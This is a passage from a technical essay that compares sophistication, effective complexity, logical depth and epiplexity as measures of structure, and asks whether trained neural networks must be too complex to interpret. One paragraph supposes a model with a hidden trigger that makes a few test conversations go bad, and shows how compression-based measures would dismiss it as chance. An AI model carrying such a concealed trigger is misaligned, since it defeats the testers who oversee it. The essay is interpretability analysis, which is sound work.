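Suppose someone did show that a trained network had a sophistication of a billion bits. Memorised telephone numbers and the arbitrary order of interchangeable units would contribute almost nothing to that figure. All billion bits would describe regularities, and every nearly shortest description of the network would have a model at least that long. Any shorter summary in the form of a program that always halts would miss patterns worth more than c bits. This is closer than a high K to what people mean when they say that nobody could sum up how a network works.

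Even so, an object can contain a lot of structure that nobody can summarise and still consist of small pieces that people can use separately. For example, the halting table for programs shorter than n bits has a sophistication of almost n bits, which can be proved in nearly the same way as the table's depth. But a reader can look up a program in the table by reading only one entry.

However, the entries of the halting table are not independent, which affects the score. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, studied pairs of objects using a version of depth that converts running times into program lengths. The depth of a pair is roughly the larger of the first object's depth and the second's depth given the first, not their sum. Sophistication follows a similar rule with some distortion.

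For example, imagine a library of a million unrelated rules, each with a sophistication of at most 1,000 bits. If the significance level is high enough to allow for the extra bits needed to join the rules together, the whole library is hardly more sophisticated than its most sophisticated rule, even though the rules' separate sophistications could add up to a billion bits. This is because a model of little more than 1,000 bits can specify a time limit long enough for all the rules and an interpreter that stops when the limit runs out. The rules themselves then become data. A person who wanted to learn the library would still have to learn a million rules.

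This makes sophistication a poor measure of how much there is to read. There can be an enormous amount of material even when the score is low, and looking things up can still be easy when it is high.

Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody could prove that a particular network's file is one of them. Because sophistication never exceeds K by more than a constant, a proof that a file was highly sophisticated would also prove that it had a high K. By Chaitin's theorem, no formal system can prove that a string's K is above a certain limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, and contrasts it with the terabytes of information in frontier AI models.

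### Why one number is not enough

Sophistication also depends on the significance level, sometimes extremely. Antunes and colleagues proved that, for any large enough c, the sophistication of infinitely many strings falls by at least three-quarters of their length when the level rises from c to c plus a fixed multiple of log c. If c is 1,000, log₂ c is about 10, so the level rises by a small multiple of ten bits. A million-bit string of this kind would lose at least 750,000 bits of sophistication.

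The strings in the proof look almost random. Each has a description only slightly shorter than the string itself, and no short model can account for the difference. To find such a string, we list all strings of a certain length and run all programs in parallel. We cross out every string that has too short a program, and every string a short model could produce within the permitted total length. The first string we never cross out has the required property.

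At the lower significance level, a description has to achieve the small saving, and that takes a model almost as long as the string. At the higher level, we can dismiss the saving as a coincidence, so a program that mostly copies its data is good enough.

No one has a principled reason to prefer one of these levels to the other. K depends on the choice of universal machine, and an interpreter that translates between two machines can easily be thousands of times longer than the change in c that causes the collapse. Two researchers who agree about everything in a string could therefore choose different machines and report figures that differ by most of the string's length.

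Antunes and Fortnow tried to fix this with *coarse sophistication*, which adds c to the sophistication as a penalty and takes the smallest total over all values of c. This gives a single number without requiring a choice of c. But someone still has to choose the penalty's weight, and Antunes and colleagues point out that a slight change in the weight can also change the result drastically.

They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c rather than a single number. Bédard likewise reads it from a *description profile*, a graph of how short the total description can be for each length of model. For the coin record, the function is almost flat. Once c is large enough to cover the fixed code, the sophistication stays at a few dozen bits until c reaches about 531,000, when the model that allows any million flips becomes acceptable. We can therefore say that the record has very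 little structure without choosing an exact c. For the strings that Antunes and colleagues constructed, the function drops so abruptly that no single value is a fair measure of their structure. Anyone who claims that a network is highly sophisticated would need to show that its sophistication stays high over a range of c wider than the difference between one reasonable universal machine and another.

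## Effective complexity: regularities relative to a chosen description

A pattern counts towards an object's sophistication if it shortens the description enough, whether or not anyone is interested in it. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed *effective complexity* in 1996, and developed it further in 2003, to also take account of what an investigator is trying to explain. In nontechnical terms, they define an object's effective complexity as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". They think this comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by complexity, although it would take many different quantities to cover everything the word suggests.

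### Total information

Gell-Mann and Lloyd describe an object with a probability distribution over strings, which we can think of as a theory of how the object came about. A good theory should be short. It should also leave little to chance, because "anything could have happened" is a short theory of every object but explains none of them. Entropy measures how much a theory leaves to chance. The entropy of a distribution E, written H(E), is roughly the average number of bits it takes to specify the outcome for someone who already knows E. The *total information* is the sum of the two:

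Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E),

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that calculates E's probabilities and its entropy. This resembles a two-part description, with the distribution as the model.

The object must also be a *typical* outcome of the distribution. Without this condition, the best theory of any object would be "the outcome is always a single 0", which is very short and has no entropy. A million flips of a coin that lands heads one time in ten have an entropy of about 469,000 bits, and a typical record of them has a probability of about 2^−469,000. A record with equal numbers of heads and tails has a probability of about 2^−1,737,000, so this distribution is a poor theory of that record.

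An object may be typical under many theories whose total information is close to the smallest possible. Gell-Mann and Lloyd choose whichever of these theories has the shortest description, and the length of that description is the object's effective complexity.

### A definition with two tolerances

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made this precise. Their definition has two tolerances. The first, δ, limits how much less likely the object may be than a typical outcome. The second, Δ, is the number of bits by which the total information may exceed K(x). The effective complexity of a string x is then the smallest K(E) among all distributions E that satisfy

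E(x) ≥ 2^(−(1+δ)H(E)) and Σ(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

The second condition refers to K(x) because that is about the smallest total possible. A distribution that always produces x has zero entropy and takes about K(x) bits to describe. No other distribution can do much better if δ is small, because a description of E plus at most about (1+δ)H(E) further bits gives a program for x.

Both conditions are necessary. A record of a million tails passes the typicality test for the biased coin because it is more likely than a typical record. But a few dozen bits are enough to describe that record, so a theory with a total of 469,000 bits fails the second condition.

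Ay and colleagues illustrate the definition with a graph that has entropy on the horizontal axis and description length on the vertical axis. Each dot represents a distribution for which x is typical. A diagonal line slopes down from K(x) on the vertical axis to K(x) on the horizontal axis, and hardly any dots lie below it. The dots between this line and a parallel line Δ bits higher represent good theories. The effective complexity of x is the height of the lowest of these dots.

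For the biased-coin record with exactly 100,000 heads, the distribution that always produces the record is at the top left of the strip. "Any million flips with 100,000 heads" is near the bottom right. Its height, about 40 bits plus some fixed code, is the record's effective complexity. "Any million flips" is lower still, but its entropy puts it far outside the strip.

### Simple strings and complex ones

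Ay and colleagues proved that incompressible strings have very low effective complexity. Take the theory that every string of length n is equally likely. Its entropy is n bits, and describing it takes little more than log₂(n) bits, because only n has to be specified. Every string of that length is typical for it. An incompressible string's K is also about n bits, so the theory's total information, its description length plus its entropy, is barely higher than K. The effective complexity of a million fair coin flips is therefore only a few dozen bits, apart from fixed code.

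Ay and colleagues also proved that there are strings of every length whose effective complexity is close to their length. If δ is 1%, some million-bit string has an effective complexity of about 990,000 bits, minus some much smaller terms. So Gell-Mann and Lloyd were not quite right when they made the more sweeping claim that "if we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!"

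The proof uses non-stochastic strings, which are not typical members of any set with a short description. Peter Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi had already proved that such strings exist. Suppose one had low effective complexity, so that some distribution E with a short description was a good theory of it. We could then form the set of all strings that E makes likely enough to pass the typicality test. This set's description is hardly longer than E's, and because probabilities add up to 1, the set has at most 2^((1+δ)H(E)) members. Since E's total information is close to the string's K, the string would be a nearly typical member of the set. But a non-stochastic string can't be a typical member of a set with such a short description, so any good theory of it must have a long description.

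Such strings are very unusual. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010), in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, considered any random source whose statistics stay the same over time. If Δ is a fixed percentage of the string's length n, however small, then almost every output has an effective complexity of little more than log₂(n) bits once n is large enough.

This is true however complicated the source is, even if no program can calculate its probabilities. The theory in the proof is "any string of this length that the Lempel-Ziv compressor shrinks below a certain size". Lempel-Ziv is a standard file compressor that, for long enough outputs, compresses any such source almost as well as possible. The theory's total is therefore nearly minimal, even though the theory includes nothing about the source except roughly how compressible its output is. Ay and colleagues conclude that effective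 complexity needs modifying if it is to reflect the complexity of the process behind a string, and suggest adding constraints.

### Saying which regularities count

Constraints distinguish effective complexity from sophistication. An investigator can specify a set of acceptable theories, and the effective complexity is then the length of the shortest good theory in that set. Ay and colleagues give two reasons to add constraints. First, the investigator may consider some feature too important to dismiss as chance. For example, a physicist might accept only theories of the universe that explain why the fine-structure constant, which determines the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. Second, the investigator may know something about how the data arose. Someone who records the microscopic state of a gas, for instance, usually also knows its temperature.

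Suppose a hospital flips a fair coin a million times and uses the first 1,000 flips to decide which patients in a trial get a drug and which get a placebo. A statistician who only wants to know whether the coin is fair can use the theory that all records of a million flips are equally likely, which gives the record an effective complexity of about 20 bits. A doctor who wants to know which patients got the drug needs a theory that specifies the first 1,000 flips. The shortest such theory lists those flips and leaves the rest to chance, so the effective complexity is about 1,020 bits. The two theories have nearly the same total information, because the doctor's has 1,000 more bits of description and 1,000 fewer bits of entropy. For someone who considered every flip important, the effective complexity would be about a million bits.

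The effective complexity of the text of Legg's three-step predictor also depends heavily on the constraints. Without constraints, it is low, like the text's sophistication, because the digits of the stored number, h, count as random. But if we want the theory to guarantee that the predictor works, we accept only distributions in which every possible outcome is the text of a predictor that learns all sequences with a K of up to a million bits. Anyone with a program for such a distribution could use it to find a text with nonzero probability, and that text would be a general predictor. By Legg's theorem, the distribution's description must therefore be nearly a million bits long.

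With this constraint, Legg's lower bound carries over to effective complexity, because the constraint requires the theory to explain the digits of h too. But nobody needs those digits to understand how the predictor works.

### McAllister's objection

McAllister (2003), in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, argues that an object has no unique effective complexity. For data about the world, the value depends on the investigators' interests. For a string with no physical interpretation, the value is close to zero, equal to K or arbitrary, depending on how we pick out the regular part. The hospital's record can have all three kinds of value. McAllister concludes that effective complexity is not a suitable measure of information content.

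McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the example of sea level, where oceanographers find several patterns in the same data and attribute them to different causes. The sea is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of variations in gravity. It is about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, partly because of tides, winds and currents. An ellipsoid is a simple description if we ignore the smaller differences, but a ship's pilot in Panama has to account for them. McAllister argues that all such patterns are equally real, and that the line between pattern and noise depends on the aims of the research.

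Gell-Mann accepted that we must choose a level of detail before measuring complexity, a step physicists call coarse-graining. For example, ecologists comparing two forests must decide whether to count only the larger species or to include microorganisms and even viruses. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) also notes that effective complexity depends on the "eye of the beholder". But effective complexity has a unique value once we have fixed the level of detail, the constraints, the tolerances and the universal machine.

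McAllister is therefore right that effective complexity is not a property of an object alone, but people can still use it to compare objects under the same choices. They can do this only in theory, because nobody can compute K. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) includes effective complexity among several classic measures that originated as thought experiments and are not practical tools. A pessimist who claims that a network has high effective complexity must specify the description of the network and the constraints that the claim assumes.

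Adding a constraint can only raise the score or leave it the same, because the theory must still account for the whole string while meeting an extra requirement. A coarser level of detail, however, replaces the string with a different one, which may be much simpler. For example, a century of hourly temperatures at one place is more than 870,000 numbers, while the yearly averages are only 100.

### Explaining part of a model

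In *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations*, Petersen replies to a later version of McAllister's objection, which concerns a temperature record. The record contains daily and yearly cycles, slower cycles due to sunspots and the Earth's precession, and recent climate warming. McAllister argued that compression-based methods must select one pattern and disregard the others. Petersen answers that the best compression would include all the patterns that help to explain the data. Each is a partial explanation, and a meteorologist and a climate scientist can study different ones without disagreeing.

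If Petersen is right, there can be a single best account of all the data, but hardly anyone needs it. The same is true of AI models. We explain some aspects of a model for some purpose, such as finding out why it refused a loan or what goals it has. Even if the shortest good theory of all the weights takes a billion bits, that isn't a lower bound on the length of these explanations. For example, "it plays to win" is enough to predict that a strong chess program with fifty million weights will beat a beginner, though not which moves it will make.

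This doesn't prove that the goals of advanced AI models are simple. A model might have thousands of separate tendencies that no short description covers, and even a short description could be hard to find in the weights. But a pessimist about interpretability would need a lower bound on the complexity of the goals themselves, which neither Legg's theorem nor the results of Ay and colleagues provide.

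A short explanation can also leave out the part that matters most. Suppose testers have a million conversations with a model and mark each one as good or bad. Ten are bad, all because of a hidden trigger in the conversation. Given the conversations, the theory that each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong leaves about 180 bits of entropy. If describing the trigger takes 300 bits, including it increases the total information, so the best theory by this standard treats the ten failures as bad luck. If describing the trigger takes only 100 bits, including it reduces the total by about 80 bits, but if Δ is 200, the measure still selects the shorter theory that leaves it out.

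Petersen measures the value of a partial explanation by how many bits it saves in describing the full one. By that standard, the trigger has very little value, although a safety team might care about it more than anything else in the record. Scientists have made similar mistakes about what to ignore. In McAllister's example, astronomers studying starlight dismissed the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere added to their measurements. Those lines were noise for studying stars, but they contained useful information about the atmosphere.

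The safety team can add the constraint that a theory must account for every bad conversation. The explanation then has to include the trigger, even if that takes 300 bits. But the team can impose this constraint only if testing turned up the failures and someone marked them as bad.

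## Why depth, sophistication and effective complexity agree

Logical depth counts steps of computation, while sophistication and effective complexity count bits of description. But the three measures give nearly the same result for every string, as long as effective complexity has no constraints. They therefore amount to a single alternative for a pessimist who gives up on Kolmogorov complexity (K), and a poor one, because trained models almost certainly score low on it.

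### Converting time into bits

To compare depth with the other two measures, Antunes and colleagues convert running times into program lengths. They use the inverse busy beaver function bb(t), which is the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. A string's *rescaled depth* is bb of its logical depth, so it is a number of bits.

Enormous running times become small numbers on this scale. The Python command `for i in range(10**24):0` counts to 10^24, which takes more steps than the 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3. The command has 24 eight-bit characters, so bb(10^24) is at most 192 bits on a machine that runs Python. Replacing `10**24` with `10**10**10` adds only 32 bits, but the number of steps then exceeds a number written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A string with a rescaled depth of a million bits must take longer to compute than any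 program shorter than a million bits can run before halting.

Antunes and colleagues proved that rescaled depth and sophistication agree up to logarithmic terms. If |x| is the length of x, there is a constant e such that, for every significance level c and every long enough x,

rescaled depth of x at level c + e log|x| ≤ soph_c(x) + e log|x|,

and the same holds with the two measures swapped. For GPT-3's weights, log₂|x| is about 41, so the permitted error is a fixed multiple of 41 bits.

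The change in significance level is necessary. For infinitely many strings, the rescaled depth at some fixed level is nearly the string's full length, while the sophistication at level zero stays below a fixed number of bits. The theorem is therefore about the curves we get by varying the significance level c, not single values.

### Why the two measures agree

Suppose x has a sophistication of 1,000 bits. Then some 1,000-bit program p produces x from, say, a million bits of data, and p and the data together are nearly as short as the shortest program for x. Since p halts on every input, there is a longest time, t, that it takes on data of that length. A program can find t by running p on all such data. This program runs for more than t steps, and it is only slightly longer than 1,000 bits because it contains just p, the number one million and some fixed code. Producing x from p and its data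 takes at most t steps, so the rescaled depth of x is not much more than 1,000 bits.

For the other direction, suppose a million-bit program for x is nearly the shortest, and some 1,000-bit program runs at least as long before halting. We run all programs of both lengths in parallel. Whenever a million-bit program halts, we add its output to a list, and whenever a 1,000-bit program halts, we draw a line under the list. We draw at most 2^1000 lines, and x appears above the last one.

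The lines divide the list into batches. We can describe the batch that contains x using only its number, which takes at most 1,000 bits, and the two program lengths. The batch can serve as the model in a two-part description of x.

We also have to check that this description isn't too long. If the batch has 2^δ members, picking out x takes δ bits. The whole list has at most 2^1,000,000 entries, so it contains at most 2^(1,000,000−δ) batches of that size or larger. Identifying the batch among these takes 1,000,000 − δ bits. Adding the δ bits for x gives a total of a million bits plus logarithmic terms, so x has a sophistication of at most about 1,000 bits.

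The members of a batch may have nothing in common except when their programs halted, so the same batch could contain a photograph and a contract. The batch satisfies the definition of a model, but most people wouldn't call it an explanation of the photograph.

Unconstrained effective complexity agrees with the other two because sets and probability distributions are nearly interchangeable here. Given a good theory of x, the set of all strings that the theory makes likely enough is a good model of x. In the other direction, we can turn a set into a theory by making all its members equally likely. But the tolerance δ in the definition of effective complexity has to be tiny. Ay and colleagues showed that the two measures may differ in significance level by about δ times K(x), which is ten billion bits if δ is 1% and K(x) is a trillion bits.

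The agreement does not extend to effective complexity with constraints, which can be far higher, as with the text of Legg's three-step predictor.

### A threshold for depth

Ay and colleagues had already found that strings with more than a very modest effective complexity must be astronomically deep. Let k be the length of the shortest program for x, and let f be any increasing function that a program can compute. Their theorem states that if the effective complexity of x is greater than

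K(k) + K(f) + K(z) + a constant,

then the depth of x at significance level z is greater than f(k). The tolerance Δ must be somewhat larger than z, and x must meet a technical condition that most strings satisfy.

If k is about a million, K(k) is at most about 30 bits. We can choose f to be a tower of powers, k^k^k…, with k copies of k. This function has a short description, so it hardly raises the threshold. A string whose effective complexity is only modestly above 30 bits plus the length of some fixed code must therefore take more steps to compute than a tower of powers with a million copies of one million.

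The proof is by contrapositive. Suppose x has a nearly shortest program that finishes within the time limit set by f. Then a good theory of x would be the uniform distribution over the outputs of all programs of about that length that halt within the limit. Stating this theory takes only the program length and the time limit, so the effective complexity of x would be below the threshold.

Ay and colleagues compare the threshold to a phase transition, like the freezing of water. Most incompressible strings are just below it and are as shallow as a string can be.

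### The same objects under four measures

In the table below, "low" means at most a few dozen bits plus some fixed code, such as the program that calculates pi. The significance level is at least that large.

| Object | K | Rescaled depth | Sophistication | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | low | low | low | low |
| A million fair coin flips | about 1,000,000 | low | low | low |
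| The first million digits of pi | low | low | low | low |
| The first million bits of Omega | about 1,000,000 | low | low | low |
| The halting table for programs shorter than n bits | about n | about n | about n | about n |
| A million-bit non-stochastic string | about 300,000 | about 300,000 | about 300,000 | about 300,000 |

The scores in the halting table's row agree because the argument that proved the table deep also works for sets and distributions. If a short model left only a few candidate tables, short programs could contradict all of them. The equivalence theorem doesn't explain this agreement. The table has 2^n − 1 entries, so the logarithm of its length is about n, and the theorem permits an error as large as the scores themselves.

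The string in the last row is a clearer case, since its scores are far larger than the logarithm of its length. Vereshchagin and Shen give a general construction for such strings. In this case, it starts with all sets that have a description of at most 300,000 bits and no more than 2^690,000 members. There are about 2^300,000 of these sets, so together they contain at most about 2^990,000 strings, far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. The construction then picks the first million-bit string that is in none of them.

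This string has a K of only about 300,000 bits, because we can find it once we know which program of at most 300,000 bits runs longest before halting. When that program stops, we have the complete list of sets and can look for the first string they leave out. The string could still be in a larger set with a short description, but it would not be typical of that set, because picking out a typical member would take more than 690,000 bits and this string takes only 300,000.

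### What a high score reveals

Any string with a high score contains a lot of information about the halting problem. Suppose x has a rescaled depth of i bits. If we know x and K(x), we can run all programs of nearly the shortest length until one of them prints x. By then, every program shorter than i bits that ever halts has already halted, because otherwise the rescaled depth would be lower. So x and K(x), which is a small number, are enough to settle the halting problem for all programs shorter than i bits.

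The converse is false. The first million bits of Omega have low scores, but we can compute a halting table with a high score from them. The computation works only if the bits are right, and with the wrong bits it might run forever. This is why it can produce a high score from low-scoring bits, even though Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a short procedure that halts on every input cannot turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one.

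### Why random processes almost never produce such strings

It is easy to see that sampling from a simple distribution rarely gives a non-stochastic string, because most samples are typical of the distribution they come from. Vereshchagin and Shen also cover random programs that might never halt. For strings of n bits, consider those that are not nearly typical of any distribution with a description of at most α bits. The probability that a random program outputs one of them is at most

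2^(−α + O(log n)),

multiplied by a constant that depends on the program. For a program of L bits, this constant is at most about 2^L. The probability therefore becomes negligible once α is well above L.

The halting problem gives an intuitive reason for this. Suppose knowing the halting table would shorten the descriptions of certain strings by at least d bits each. A random program produces a string x with a probability of about 2^−K(x), so a random program with access to the table would be at least 2^d times as likely to produce each of these strings. Even then, their total probability couldn't exceed 1, so without the table it is at most 2^−d. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin compares a mathematical sequence of this kind to a password, because nobody can guess a substantial amount about either.

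Levin goes further and argues that such strings do not occur in nature. His *Independence Postulate* limits the *mutual information* of two sequences, which is the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of instructions, such as an internet address, are enough to find the other in the physical world. Levin postulates that their mutual information is less than n + k plus a small constant.

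*Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) applies this to Omega. A formula of roughly log m bits defines the first m bits of Omega, so although those bits might exist somewhere in the world, any instructions for finding them must be nearly m bits long. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about the beginning of the halting table.

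Levin accepts that nobody can prove the postulate, and likens it to the principle that we can't generate power from uniform heat. His evidence is a set of proven conservation laws, under which computation, randomness or any combination of the two can't significantly increase the information that a string contains about a particular mathematical sequence. Scientists have explained complicated processes by reducing them to simpler computational or random ones, so a source of unlimited halting information would have to be an elementary process with no further explanation.

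### Why trained models should have low scores

Training software takes data and random numbers, runs for a set number of steps and returns weights. Since it halts on any data, Vereshchagin and Shen's result applies. If the data and random numbers are typical of some distribution, running the software on everything in that distribution gives a new distribution of weights, and the actual weights will be typical of it. The new distribution's description is longer than the original's only by the length of the software.

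For example, suppose the software has 10 million bits, and the data and random numbers are typical of a distribution that takes 20 million bits to describe. Then the weights score at most about 30 million bits on all three measures, at a significance level of a little over 10 million. By comparison, GPT-3's weights take up 2.8 trillion bits. Making the network a thousand times larger adds only the few bits of software needed to specify its new size, so the limit hardly rises. If the data remain typical of a distribution this simple, these measures cannot show that models must become less interpretable as they grow.

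The argument therefore assumes that the training data are stochastic. One way to justify this is to suppose that the world works like a computer program with random inputs, and that its laws and starting conditions are either simple or random. We could then treat the data as the output of one random program, which contains the laws of nature and instructions for finding the data. If this program has L bits, the probability that the data have a score above L + d is at most about 2^−d, apart from logarithmic terms. Bédard similarly assumes that the objects around us come from unknown computable processes. He connects this assumption with the physical Church-Turing thesis, the view that a universal computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like.

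The other option is to accept Levin's postulate and apply it directly to the weights. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify where a company stores the weights and another 1,000 to define the halting table. Then the weights contain at most about 2,000 bits of information about halting, plus Levin's constant. Their scores can't be much higher than that, because a high score requires a similar amount of information about halting.

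Even the many mathematical results on the internet about which programs halt contain little information in this sense. For example, anyone who knows the fifth busy beaver value, which fits into 26 bits, can work out which five-state machines halt by running each one for that many steps. Levin similarly argues that all mathematical publications together contain little information about the sequence of all true statements of arithmetic.

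Kurt Gödel thought that mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms in a way that no machine could imitate, and that every clearly posed yes-or-no question in mathematics might be solvable in this way. If so, human writing could contain a growing amount of halting information, and a model trained on it might acquire some. Levin's postulate rules this out, but using it to refute Gödel would assume what is in dispute. Even if Gödel was right, a pessimist would have to show that this information makes up much of what a trained model contains.

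### Versions that the argument does not cover

A pessimist could choose a stricter version of sophistication. The batches in the equivalence proof are poor explanations, and some researchers have proposed excluding models like them by requiring a short program that halts on every input and computes the model from the string. Antunes and colleagues report that this version can be much larger than ordinary sophistication, and that some statistical experiments produce strings with high values with non-negligible probability. Trained models' low scores on the ordinary measures therefore don't establish that they would score low on this one. But a pessimist would still need to show that real training runs resemble those experiments.

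Effective complexity with constraints is also outside the argument.

The measures can also disagree when the reader already has other information, such as the training data. Bédard shows this with *antistochastic* strings, which have almost no good models apart from the string itself. Suppose such a string has a million bits and a K of 600,000, and we cut it in half. Given the first half, the second has a sophistication of about 100,000 bits but a rescaled depth of about 600,000. The first half looks like coin flips, but it contains hidden halting information, as Omega does. According to Bédard, the size of the gap depends on how hard this information is to extract. If Levin is right, ordinary training data contain hardly any of it, so the gap should be small for the models that researchers study.

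A low score is also weak evidence that a network can be interpreted, because an interpreter with a huge time limit could be an acceptable model of both a well-organised network and one that nobody can follow. Antunes and colleagues note that Gell-Mann and Lloyd had suggested limiting the time a program may take to calculate a theory's probabilities, a limit that the unbounded definition leaves out.

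## Measures for readers and models with limited computing time

Trained models score low on the unbounded measures partly because those measures allow theories that nobody could use. One such theory is that the weights are "whatever this training software produces from typical data". To calculate how likely that makes a particular set of weights, we would have to run the software on every possible dataset with every possible choice of random numbers. If we count only programs that finish within a time limit, we can't use this theory, so a pessimist about interpretability can try again to show that capable models are complex.

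### Complexity with a time limit

*Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Bédard notes that Kolmogorov's original paper on K proposed studying how long a program must be for a given limit on its running time. Kᵗ never increases as t grows, and it equals K once t is large enough.

The 4,000-bit program for the first million digits of pi needs a few seconds. If the time limit is too short for any such calculation but long enough to copy the digits out, the program has to contain them, and Kᵗ is about 3.3 million bits, while K is still at most about 4,000. The gap between the two values is the string's *computational depth*:

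depthᵗ(x) = Kᵗ(x) − K(x).

*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) describes a trade-off in which extra "help bits" shorten the computation. At the short time limit, the digits of pi have a computational depth of about 3.3 million bits, but at a limit of a few seconds they have almost none. Coin flips have almost none at any limit, because even unlimited time doesn't shorten their description. Computational depth measures the extra bits needed within a fixed time, while logical depth measures the time needed with a fixed number of extra bits.

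Kᵗ also avoids the halting problem. We can compute it for a string x by running every program up to about the length of x for t steps and finding the shortest one that prints x. This is infeasible except for very short strings, but because Kᵗ is computable, Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular file has a high Kᵗ.

However, Kᵗ ignores the time it takes to find the short program. A pseudorandom generator can quickly turn a secret 256-bit seed into a gigabyte that looks like coin flips. The gigabyte's Kᵗ is only a few thousand bits, since a program can contain the generator and the seed, but someone who has only the gigabyte has no practical way to recover the seed. Interpretability researchers similarly start with the weights, and a short, fast description helps them only if they can find it.

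### The coffee automaton

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) wanted a measure that rises and then falls as cream mixes into coffee. Coffee with a layer of cream on top is easy to describe, and so is evenly mixed coffee. In between, the cream forms tendrils that are much harder to describe.

Entropy can't measure this because it keeps rising as the liquids mix. Sophistication stays near zero throughout. In a simulation with simple rules, a good model of the cup at any moment is the set of all states that are about as likely as the current one. Describing this set takes only the simulation's code, the size of the cup and the number of steps so far. For a grid 100 cells wide after a million steps, the size and step count take 27 bits, however intricate the tendrils are. Aaronson and colleagues point out that this argument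 fails if we limit the time for listing the set and finding the current state in it. But they knew of no efficient way to estimate time-limited sophistication, so they used a file compressor instead.

The simulated cup was a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped a random pair of neighbouring cells with different contents. To measure the cup's complexity, the researchers blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the square around it. They then sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size rose and then fell, while that of the unblurred grid kept rising. The peak grew in proportion to the cup's width.

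They also simulated cream particles that moved independently and could share a cell. This version at first showed a similar rise and fall, but most of it was an artefact. Near the boundary between two levels, small random fluctuations pushed cells from one level to the other, and gzip used bits to record these changes. The researchers then used seven levels and moved cells to the most common level in their row if they were only one level away from it. The peak remained for the swapping particles but largely disappeared for the independent ones.

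"Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems: The Coffee Automaton" also proves that the version in which cream particles move independently never becomes complex. The expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time, and when the amounts are averaged over large enough squares, they rarely stray far from the expected ones. The width of the cup and the number of steps are therefore almost enough to reconstruct the blurred picture. There is no proof that the version with swapping particles does become complex, because a compressor can show only that something is simple.

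### Networks that become simpler when they generalise

In the coffee simulation, someone has to decide how much to blur. For a neural network, a more natural choice is to ignore any detail that hardly affects performance. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* to follow networks through *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones.

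The researchers trained small transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113, where numbers start again from zero after 112, like hours on a clock. Each operation had 12,769 equations. The networks trained on 20% of them for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division.

An automatic search estimated a network's complexity by looking for the smallest file that preserved the network's performance. It replaced the weight matrices with simpler ones of lower rank where that helped, rounded the numbers, and compressed the result with bzip2. It rejected any version whose training loss differed from the original's by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance was 1 in the main experiments, which is fairly generous, since guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

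With regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage needless detail in the weights, a network's compressed size rose while it memorised its examples and fell when it began to generalise. Without it, the networks stayed complex and never generalised. The pattern held for different tolerances. When the original weights were compressed directly with bzip2, however, the size barely changed during training, because random leftovers from training took up most of the file. The full method compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better.

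The networks became simpler as they became more general, which suggests that a more capable model need not be more complex. But modular arithmetic has short rules that a small network can apply quickly, and nobody knows of such rules for predicting text.

### Epiplexity

Replacing K with Kᵗ in the definition of sophistication, the obvious way to adapt it to a limited reader, makes every string look simple. The interpreter with a timer, already a loophole in ordinary sophistication, becomes a good enough model for every string, because the string's shortest fast program always finishes before the timer runs out. So no string can score higher than the length of the interpreter.

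In January 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a different measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. *Epiplexity* is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. The definition considers programs P that assign a probability to every possible dataset. Within a time limit T, each program must be able both to calculate the probability of any given dataset and to generate random datasets with the right probabilities. If X is the data, regarded as random, the best program P* is the one that minimises

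|P| + the expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of X is |P*|. The second term, for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that remains unpredictable. This is another two-part description, but one in which the model must be fast enough to use. An interpreter that runs random programs can generate data quickly, but calculating the probability of one particular output would require trying an enormous number of programs.

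This definition gives a sensible answer for pseudorandom data. The seed is random, so the program has to predict the output without containing it. Finzi and colleagues proved that for any reader limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though its Kᵗ is low.

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods takes the amount by which the network's loss exceeds its final value at each training token (a word, character or other unit that the model reads) and adds these amounts up. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 1 bit per token over a billion tokens, the estimate is a billion bits.

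We can estimate how many bits of information a trained network contains by imagining that we send its training data to someone who is training an identical copy. Each token would take as many bits to send as the network's current loss on it. At the end, the recipient would have both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits needed to send the data using the final network leaves an estimate of the bits in the network itself. This isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. In October 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* partly justified the estimate by proving that, up to a correction term, it is an upper bound on one kind of description length for the trained weights.

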